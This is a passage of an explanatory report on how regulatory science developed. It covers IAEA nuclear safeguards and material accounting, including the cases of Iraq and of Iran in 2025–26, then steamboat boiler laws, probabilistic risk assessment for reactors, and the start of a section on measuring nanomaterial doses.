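A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and obtaining these is the main obstacle to making one. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise this to about 4 per cent for power stations, and uranium at 20 per cent or above counts as highly enriched. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants chemically extract it from the spent fuel.

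The IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons gives the technical aim as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion here means taking material out of peaceful use. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb, after allowing for losses in processing. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, give the values that inspectors use:

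| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Either of these in spent fuel | The same amounts | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

The time limits reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a form it could use in a weapon, assuming it already has secret plants ready to do so.

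### Declarations, measurements and visits

A state under comprehensive safeguards must declare all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors visit to check that the plants match the declared designs. They divide each plant into accounting zones, audit the operator's records for each zone, and compare those records with their own counts and measurements.

Checking nuclear material at an ordinary power station is fairly easy, because it comes in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. They can measure the radiation from fresh fuel without opening it, and spent fuel gives off a visible glow under water. Cameras and seals show whether anyone has opened the reactor between visits. Inspectors also compare dates and records across a country, since a government could borrow material from one plant to fill a gap at another.

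Plants that handle powders and liquids are harder to check. Inspectors send samples to the IAEA's laboratory, and a network of national laboratories helps analyse them, partly to guard against bias. Since the 1990s inspectors have also taken environmental samples, such as dust wiped from surfaces. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium, a few particles of highly enriched uranium would suggest that its declaration is incomplete.

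The standard agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so an unexplained loss of material can be enough for a case, even if inspectors haven't caught anyone removing it or proved that it went into a bomb. The IAEA's director general reports such cases to its Board of Governors, which represents member states and can refer cases to the UN Security Council. The IAEA can withdraw its own assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force.

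### The accounting problem

At the end of each accounting period, the operator measures the stock and compares it with the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

An honest plant would always get zero if every measurement were perfect, but measurement errors make the result vary by chance. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an overall measurement error of 1 per cent, the standard deviation of the result is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

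An advisory group of outside experts recommended in the 1970s that inspectors should have a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. With normally distributed errors, the smallest diversion that meets the stricter version follows in two steps:

- To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg.
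- To push the result above that level 95 per cent of the time, the diversion must exceed it by another 1.645 × 80 kg.

The total is 3.29 × 80, or about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs. If the state took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6 per cent, barely higher than the 5 per cent chance when nothing is missing.

In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation of this kind, which gave 246 kg for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, according to Lyman (2005), *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airline passengers did after the attacks of September 2001. That could help at a small plant, but at Rokkasho, to have a 95 per cent chance of catching an 8 kg diversion, inspectors would have to raise the alarm in about 94 per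 cent of the years when nothing was diverted. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities*, warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch the system off.

To solve the problem, better instruments would have to cut the error from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Kuperman and his co-authors found that the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was 1 per cent in 1990 and still 1 per cent in 2001.

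Inspectors could also close the books more often, so that less plutonium passes through in each period:

| Accounting period | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Smallest diversion detected (95 per cent chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| Month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out the error in measuring what is still in the pipes and tanks, which does not shrink when the accounting period is shorter. Weekly accounts would in theory detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But stopping a large plant, cleaning it out and measuring everything takes about a week, so operators would have to estimate the stock from instruments while the plant runs.

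A patient state could also take about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly standard deviation. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the smallest loss that the whole year's accounts would reveal is about 37 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every week, the errors add up and the smallest detectable loss returns to 263 kg.

The IAEA knew it could not meet its own goal at such plants. For a time it used a looser standard based on what existing instruments could detect. The reactor standards Weinberg described also followed what engineers could achieve, but this made them stricter, while the IAEA had to accept less protection than its experts wanted. The agency dropped the looser standard from the criteria it issued in 1991. Lyman suspects that this partly served to hide how poor the accounting was.

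### Plutonium missing from the books

Large discrepancies have occurred in practice. At a plant in Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from plutonium, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the operator could not account for 69 kg of plutonium. It could measure the powder in place, but only with an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg. Even if the missing plutonium was all in the equipment, the measurement was too imprecise to rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and by November 1996 had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg.

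The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In January 2003 Japan admitted that since 1977 the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel it received was estimated to contain. A few months later Japan attributed 147 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could have measured the waste well enough to give such precise figures.

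At the Thorp reprocessing plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing 190 kg of plutonium into the building, and nobody noticed for about eight months. The plant's accounting department saw the first signs in March 2005, while several safety instruments were faulty. None of the plutonium had left the site, but it was enough for more than 20 bombs, and the inspectors were supposed to detect the loss of one bomb's worth within a month.

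*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) states that no significant diversion of declared material has occurred under the standard agreement. This is probably right for most countries, whose material is mainly in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count. The claim is less certain for large plutonium plants, because the accounts alone would probably have missed a small diversion.

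### What seals and cameras add

Inspectors therefore rely heavily on containment and surveillance: sealing material in and watching the ways out. At some reprocessing plants they seal the tanks of plutonium solution and film the spent fuel on its way to the machine that chops it up. If a seal is intact, inspectors don't need to measure the contents again, so measurement error matters less.

Suppose seals and cameras have an 80 per cent chance of revealing the removal of 8 kg from the plant above, and work independently of the accounts. The combined chance of detection is 1 − 0.94 × 0.20, or about 81 per cent, nearly all of it from the seals and cameras. The assumed 80 per cent is the weak point, because engineers can't estimate a camera's reliability against someone looking for its blind spot the way they estimate an instrument's error, by measuring the same sample many times. The independence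 is doubtful too, as it was for aircraft parts, because a government that controls the plant can try to defeat both checks at once.

Cameras and seals also can't cover everything in a reprocessing plant, which has too many pipes, valves and pumps. A study in the NRC's files concluded that inspectors would miss the goal for detecting slow diversion even at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year, unless its designers built in features to help them. Companies have been reluctant to let the IAEA influence their designs or see their technology. In 2004 inspectors found much of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and covers. Brazil agreed on access later that year. It was protecting commercial secrets, but a government hiding a weapons programme could give the same reason.

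### From the atomic bomb to comprehensive agreements

The United States, Britain and Canada called for "effective enforceable safeguards" in November 1945, three months after the atomic bombings of Japan. The rules took until 1997 to reach something like their present form. A rough division attributes 24 of those 52 years mainly to disagreement between governments and 28 mainly to the work of developing methods:

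| Period | Result | Years | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1957 | The IAEA | 12 | Political |
| 1957–1965 | Safeguards documents of 1961 and 1965 | 8 | Technical |
| 1965–1971 | Model for comprehensive agreements | 6 | Political |
| 1971–1991 | Detailed inspection criteria | 20 | Technical |
| 1991–1997 | Additional Protocol | 6 | Political |

The first delay was mainly political. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, but the Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned first. They could not agree, so countries that exported reactors and uranium made their own arrangements with buyers. Some sent inspectors to check records and take samples, and the IAEA later built on their methods. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, and it began work in 1957 to both promote and control nuclear energy. It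 still does both, unlike today's NRC and FAA.

The agency first tested its procedures in 1959 on a research reactor in Japan. Its first general safeguards document, issued in January 1961, covered only small reactors, those producing up to 100 megawatts of heat. The 1965 document extended the rules to larger reactors, and additions in 1966 and 1968 covered reprocessing and fuel plants. The rules developed at this pace mostly because there was little experience to draw on, since many countries were only starting to build such facilities.

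Politics nevertheless limited what the inspectors could do. The 1965 document, as later extended, required inspections to be as few, short and light as effective safeguards allowed (reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2026). The agency could ask a state to stop building or operating a plant only if the Board explicitly decided that it should. The rules applied only to the reactors and materials covered by each agreement, so a country could legally have others that no inspector ever saw.

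The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) changed this. Negotiations began in 1965, and inspection was one of the hardest subjects. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspection blank. The treaty came into force in 1970 and required member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. A committee of nearly 50 countries needed 82 meetings to write the model agreement for these safeguards, which the Board approved in 1971.

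Turning the agreement into detailed inspection criteria took another 20 years. Dozens of governments had to set up accounting systems, and inspectors needed instruments, a laboratory and procedures for each kind of plant. Around 1980 an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin* acknowledged that the agency had little experience with reprocessing plants and none with enrichment plants, which had only just come under safeguards. The agency distributed its full criteria to member states in 1990 and began using them in 1991. Carlson and his co-authors consider it fortunate that the agency had those two decades to prepare.

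### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq had joined the NPT and signed a comprehensive agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited its declared facilities regularly. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency much wider access. Inspectors found undeclared uranium enrichment, experiments in extracting plutonium, and work on a bomb design. Some of this work took place in buildings next to ones they had been inspecting.

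The agency had checked that Iraq's declaration was correct but had made little effort to find out whether it was complete. Several features of the system encouraged this:

- Routine inspections could go only to agreed points within declared facilities.
- A state did not have to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of one in secret.
- Countries did not report exports of specialised equipment to the IAEA, and Iraq had bought a great deal of it.
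- The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but governments saw this as hostile, and it had no information about where to look.

The standard agreement required Iraq to declare everything and obliged the agency to ensure that safeguards covered all of it. But the agreement was not meant to have inspectors search for secret plants. One official view at the time was that an international police force "roaming around in sovereign States" would be "universally unacceptable". Governments with their own intelligence services were expected to pass on any suspicions.

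Part of the problem was technical. Seismometers abroad can record a nuclear test, but a hidden enrichment plant gives no comparable signal, and inspectors in the 1970s had no method for finding one. Technical limits are a weaker excuse for missing secret work in buildings next to declared ones. Environmental sampling is especially good at detecting such work on a declared site, but the agency introduced it only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

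### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's response shows how much of the delay was political. In 1992 its Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. A year later the agency used the special inspection procedure in North Korea, where its inspectors had found signs of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused to let them see two apparent waste stores, even though they had the right to inspect and a good idea of where to look.

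In 1993 the agency began a reform named Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference. The programme separated measures that the agency could already take from those that needed new legal rights. In 1995, on schedule, the Board accepted environmental sampling at places inspectors could already visit. The measures that needed new rights took until May 1997, when the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. This suggests that governments' reluctance, rather than a lack of methods, caused most of the delay after 1995.

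A state with an Additional Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site and, when they have questions, to other places in the country. They can also take environmental samples there.

Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the agreement to strong American leadership, technical work by the agency's staff, and the willingness of the five recognised nuclear powers to accept some of the measures themselves. Iraq had also just lost a war and could not obstruct the talks. Governments still weakened the text to limit the burden on industry. The agency had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment and that inspectors check them. The protocol requires routine reports only of exports, does not provide for systematic checks,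 and excludes equipment that also has non-nuclear uses.

The protocol is also voluntary. By 2020 it was in force in 136 states, including 54 of the 63 that had both comprehensive agreements and nuclear facilities. The agency will not conclude that all nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use unless the protocol is in force there.

Counting from 1945, it took about 35 years to develop safeguards for declared material. By about 1980, inspectors were routinely judging their work against the significant quantities and time limits. It took 52 years to add the legal tools to search for undeclared material. The longer figure fits the original purpose of safeguards better, since a government that wants a bomb can simply avoid declaring the material for it.

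### Assessing a whole country

With more information, the IAEA could ask how a particular country might get a bomb and concentrate on the most plausible routes. Its analysts now combine declarations and inspection results with trade data, satellite images and information from other governments. If they find no sign of undeclared activity in a country with an Additional Protocol, the agency may inspect that country's declared plants less often. By 2010 it had applied this approach, called integrated safeguards, in 47 states.

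The reasoning is that diverted material usually needs further processing, so it is of little use to a country without a secret plant. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency can't be sure of finding every secret plant, and that a state could send the material abroad for processing. Their objection is strongest for separated plutonium, which needs so little further processing that the secret plant could be small. Low-enriched uranium would need a working enrichment plant, which is easier to notice.

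The agency extended the approach to all states with comprehensive agreements, and in 2012 several of them complained that this could lead to subjective or politically motivated conclusions. After two years of dispute, the member states required the agency in 2014 to keep strictly to its existing agreements and to consult the country concerned. Uniform criteria are easier to defend against charges of bias, but a country that knows them in advance can plan around them.

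### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran has had a comprehensive agreement since 1974. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and last stopped applying it in February 2021. At the same time it stopped giving early notice of new plants and ended the IAEA's access to its centrifuge workshops. (Centrifuges are the machines that enrich uranium.)

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

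Inspectors later returned for a time. That November, the IAEA (2025) told its Board that it had inspected many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. In September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections at the rest. Iran took no steps to carry out that agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and ended it on 20 November. Inspections stopped when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel.

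The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. By June 2026 the agency could not say how much of the uranium remained, where it was, or how many centrifuges Iran had.

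The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. Much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic near an entrance early in 2026. The images cannot show what the vehicles carried.

Even full access might not settle the matter. Once seals and cameras stop giving a continuous record, inspectors have to find and measure everything again. If they recovered 90 per cent of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Iran might say the bombs had destroyed it. Inspectors would then have to look for traces in collapsed tunnels and buildings, where it may be impossible to account for all the material exactly.

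The main obstacle, however, is political. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further American strikes, and asked for assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). Iran has a reason to hide its uranium from those who bombed it, but it would give the same reason if it meant to build a weapon. Its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections.

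On 10 June 2026 the IAEA's Board passed a resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, repeating that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material. Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by 13 November they had not seen Iran's for 17 months. They also still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

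## Slower cases: steam boilers, reactor accidents and nanomaterials

Steamboat inspectors, reactor regulators and nanomaterials regulators each went more than a decade without an essential part of regulatory science. American steamboat inspectors had legal powers for 14 years before the law specified a test for a safe boiler. Reactor regulators had engineering rules but no believable estimate of how often a serious accident would happen. Scientists still disagree about how to measure a dose of nanomaterials, which consist of particles less than about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across.

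| Milestone | Steamboat boilers (US) | Reactor accident risk (US) | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 1807 | 1944 | About 2000 |
| Recognised harm | 1816 | 1957 | 1990s |
| Agreed measure | 1852 | 1975 | Partial |
| Acceptance criterion | 1852 | 1986 | Advisory limits for a few materials |
| Binding power | 1838 | 1954 | 2006 (EU chemicals law) |
| Working system | 1852 to 1871 | 1995 | None yet |

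### Steam boilers

Robert Fulton's steamboat *Clermont* began carrying passengers on the Hudson River in 1807. Boats on the Mississippi and Ohio soon used crude but powerful high-pressure engines. The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure engines from steamboats. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that the resolution died because little time was left in the session and members had almost no information about boilers. Engineers knew little more. Some believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded.

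*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that steamboat boilers usually burst because they ran low on water. The engine drove the pump that fed water to the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at the dock to save time. The water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal, and the weakened boiler burst. Most explosions therefore happened at or near a dock.

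#### The first federal research grant

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested the theories and blew up boilers in a quarry. They found that water did not split into explosive gases, and that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also disproved the belief that water pumped into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and burst it, by showing that the pressure fell further the more water they injected.

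Few of the people who ran boilers read this. The report came out in the Institute's journal and in a separate printing of only 500 copies. It reached a wide audience in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from it.

#### Why the 1838 law failed

On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in July. It required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but did not specify what an inspector should check or what counted as safe.

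The Franklin Institute's experiments had shown what did not cause explosions, but the law contained no test based on them. Inspectors mostly just looked at the boiler, which revealed little about its strength. An inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Federal judges chose the inspectors, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) points out that the judges knew little about boilers, while most people who did know about them had a financial interest in building them.

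The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but victims brought few lawsuits, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. The law's rules on other equipment were just as vague. It required "suitable" lifeboats, and the *Henry Clay* had two lifeboats for about 500 passengers when it was lost on the Hudson in July 1852, with at least 70 deaths.

#### A test and its effect

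Congress replaced the vague standard a month later. Under the 1852 law, inspectors, now paid by the government, had to fill each passenger boat's boiler with water once a year and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure, the same factor the FAA uses in its strength test for wings. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or tears without exploding. The law also capped the working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, required a locked safety valve, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences.

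Langlois and his co-authors estimated explosion and death rates on the western rivers for each year from 1825 to 1860, along with the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Multiplying the two gives these totals:

| Period | Explosions | Per billion person-miles | Deaths | Per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838, almost entirely before the first law | 90 | 25 | 940 | 265 |
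| 1839–1852, mainly under the first law | 151 | 9 | 1,560 | 92 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 47 | 2.3 | 580 | 28 |

The explosion rate fell by almost two-thirds between the first two periods, but it was already falling before 1838, so the drop does not show that the 1838 law worked. In the economists' statistical model, the 1838 law had no detectable effect, but the 1852 law did. The model implies that about 130 explosions would have occurred between 1853 and 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, compared with the actual 47.

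Better equipment may explain part of that difference. Around 1850 boats began to use clearer water gauges and stronger boiler ends, and many had separate pumps that kept working at the dock. But new equipment spreads gradually, while explosions fell suddenly, from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, so the law probably caused most of that drop.

Langlois and colleagues suggest that government research may have improved safety more than the laws did. This is doubtful for the years before 1849, because so few copies of the results were printed that hardly any boatmen could have read them. Craftsmen's trial-and-error work on boilers better explains most of the early gains in safety.

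#### Central supervision and boilers on land

The 1852 law still left inspection to scattered local officials. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat with a badly patched boiler, exploded while carrying more than 2,400 people, mostly Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. More than 1,700 died, about three times as many as died in all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. The boat had broken the existing rules, so Congress concentrated on enforcement. In 1871 it put inspectors under a central service, set uniform qualifications for them and gave them power to limit passenger numbers.

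Regulatory science for steamboats therefore took 45 years to build, counting from 1807 to the 1852 law, or 64 years if a working system needs central supervision.

These laws did not cover boilers in factories. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, began to insure and inspect boilers. Its inspectors had a better incentive than those of 1838, because the company lost money if they passed a bad boiler. However, it had no power over owners who did not buy insurance.

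In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. The state passed a boiler law in 1907, and other states began to write conflicting rules, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in another. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers began drafting a common code in 1911 and adopted it early in 1915 as the 1914 edition. The code was a private document, so it became binding only where a state or city adopted it.

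The code demanded a much larger margin of safety than the 1852 law. Pressure p in a cylindrical boiler of radius R and wall thickness t pulls on the metal with a stress of:

stress = pR / t

A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across and made of iron a quarter of an inch thick. At a steam pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was 110 × 21 / 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. A seam with a single row of rivets is only a little over half as strong as solid plate, so it would fail at a stress of roughly 25,000 pounds per square inch. The boiler therefore had a safety factor of about 2.7. The 1914 code required a factor of five, which would have limited the same boiler to a steam pressure of about 60 pounds per square inch.

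High-pressure engines came into use around 1800, so factory boilers took about 115 years to get common rules, much longer than steamboats did. Insurers had the measurements and trained inspectors decades earlier, but no legislature had given anyone the power to shut down dangerous factory boilers in every state.

### Reactor accidents

Nuclear reactors have burst or melted too rarely for regulators to count accidents as steamboat inspectors could count explosions. The first large reactors, at Hanford in Washington state, began making plutonium for bombs in 1944. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked a committee under the physicist Edward Teller how far away people should live. According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, the committee proposed a formula:

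distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The rule required an exclusion zone with a five-mile radius around a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat. Some exclusion zones extended beyond the huge Hanford site, and the rule would have made it difficult to build power stations near the cities that needed them.

The AEC instead made designers plan for a list of "maximum credible accidents", such as a broken cooling pipe, and show that the safety systems could handle them. This is the deterministic approach, and regulators still use it. It allowed the AEC to license reactors without knowing how likely an accident was, but the AEC had to rely on judgement to decide which accidents were credible.

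#### Consequences without probabilities

In 1953, General Electric, which ran Hanford, tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster. Its statistics director proposed breaking a disaster down into a chain of small failures and combining their probabilities. After eight months, the company found that this did not work. Its engineers could not think of every way a reactor might fail, its failure records did not suit the method, and, as Bartel reports, the statisticians and engineers did not understand each other's fields.

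In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst accident its scientists could imagine at a power station. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, but could not calculate how likely this was. Some of the experts they consulted refused to estimate the probability, because doing so would suggest that it could be known. The study helped persuade Congress to limit the nuclear industry's liability for accidents.

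An update in 1965 was meant to reassure the public, but its estimates of the consequences were worse because the newer reactors were larger. The AEC then hired a contractor to show how unlikely a major accident was. The contractor's estimates ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 million billion per year. At the lowest of these probabilities, a reactor would have one major accident in about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The AEC did not believe the estimates and did not publish the update.

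The contractor's mistake was largely to underestimate common-cause failures, the same kind of shared fault that can defeat duplicate parts in an aircraft.

#### From failure rates to an accident frequency

A better method came from the aerospace industry, which had used fault trees in the Minuteman missile programme. Nuclear engineers combined fault trees with event trees, an approach now called probabilistic risk assessment.

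An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability that a system fails, tracing the failure back to individual parts. If any one of several faults is enough to disable the system, they add the faults' probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small. If several independent faults must occur together, they multiply the probabilities.

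Suppose a reactor needs electricity for its cooling pumps and has two diesel generators in case the grid fails. The fault tree for losing both generators could look like this:

- Each generator has a 1 per cent chance of not starting and a 1 per cent chance of being under repair, so it is unavailable about 2 per cent of the time.
- The chance that both are unavailable independently is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004.
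- A shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, has a 0.001 chance of disabling both.
- The total chance of losing both is about 0.0014.

The event tree then follows the accident from the start:

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The grid fails | 0.05 times a year |
| Both generators fail | 0.0014 |
| Power does not return before the core overheats | 0.2 |
| Core damage by this route | 0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.2 = 0.000014 times a year |

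This works out to about one accident in 71,000 years. If the analysts forgot the shared fault, they would get one in 250,000 years. They repeat the calculation for every starting event they can think of and add the results to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year.

#### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear energy, asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused to release it but promised a new study. It recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 1975 a team of more than 50 people had applied event trees and fault trees to two American power stations.

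The Reactor Safety Study estimated that accidents were more frequent than experts had thought, but most would do less harm. Engineers had concentrated on sudden breaks in large pipes. The team found that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk, because they happened more often.

The AEC had presented the early results too confidently. Its chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, told Congress that a major accident was as unlikely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. The comparison made the estimate seem more precise than it was, because nobody knew the failure rate of every valve in a reactor.

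In 1978 a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's method but said that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The study had too little data, could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and did not deal adequately with fires, earthquakes and human error. Its weak treatment of fires was embarrassing because a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had damaged more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. The panel also found the study's summary misleading.

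The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979 and told its staff not to rely on the numbers uncritically. According to NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, a senior official later recalled that this "had a chilling effect on the staff".

#### Three Mile Island and after

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a cooling pump stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps could not deliver water because of a maintenance error. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve. The operators misread their instruments and shut off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the core melted. Hardly any radiation reached the public.

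The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks as an important cause of core damage, although it had examined a different design and had not predicted this exact sequence. The accident showed that the study's method could find dangers the deterministic approach had neglected, but it did not prove the study's numbers right. The inquiries into the accident recommended that the NRC make more use of the method.

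The NRC still took 16 years to adopt the method formally. In 1986 it completed its safety goals, including one that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' risk of prompt accidental death. In 1988 it asked operators to examine every plant for weaknesses. That year it also issued a rule on the loss of all alternating-current power, a danger the 1975 study had identified.

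Estimates of reactor accident risk remained uncertain. A 1984 NRC review found that estimates of core damage frequency were typically around one in 10,000 years, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten. For earthquakes, fires and floods, the uncertainty was a factor of 10 to 30 in either direction, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006). A 1990 study of five plants put the frequency between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 years. In 1991 the NRC's advisers complained that staff were using probabilistic risk assessment inconsistently.

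In August 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment in all its regulatory work, as far as the methods and data allowed. It kept the deterministic rules and required the new method to complement them. This was sensible because a risk calculation can leave out an accident that nobody has thought of, but a strong containment building may still limit the damage.

Experience provides only a weak check on the estimates. American power reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years (roughly 100 reactors for 40 years), with one core melt at a large plant, in 1979. If the true frequency were one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt over that period would be 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. At one in 100,000, it would be 4 per cent. The record therefore fits the higher frequency better, although plants have improved since 1979.

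This method took 51 years to build, counting from Hanford, or 38 counting from the worst-case study of 1957. For most of that period the main obstacle was technical, because nobody knew how to combine component failures into a realistic estimate of total risk. After 1975 the main obstacle was more a lack of trust, which the exaggerated summary had made worse. In the meantime, the American public had some protection because the AEC and then the NRC inspected and licensed reactors under deterministic rules.

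### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials have become common in electronics, food, cosmetics and many other products since about 2000. Their particles are usually between 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). *Two Decades of Nanotoxicology* (2026) traces the study of their dangers to the 1990s, when toxicologists extended their work on how airborne particles affect the lungs. This was one of the cases in which scientists warned of the dangers before most of the industry existed.

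#### Why weighing a dose is not enough

Toxicologists normally measure a dose by mass. That works when a chemical dissolves, because each milligram releases about the same number of molecules. An insoluble particle reacts with the body at its surface, and the surface area of a gram of powder depends on how finely someone has ground it. For round particles of density ρ and diameter d:

surface area per gram = 6 / (ρd)

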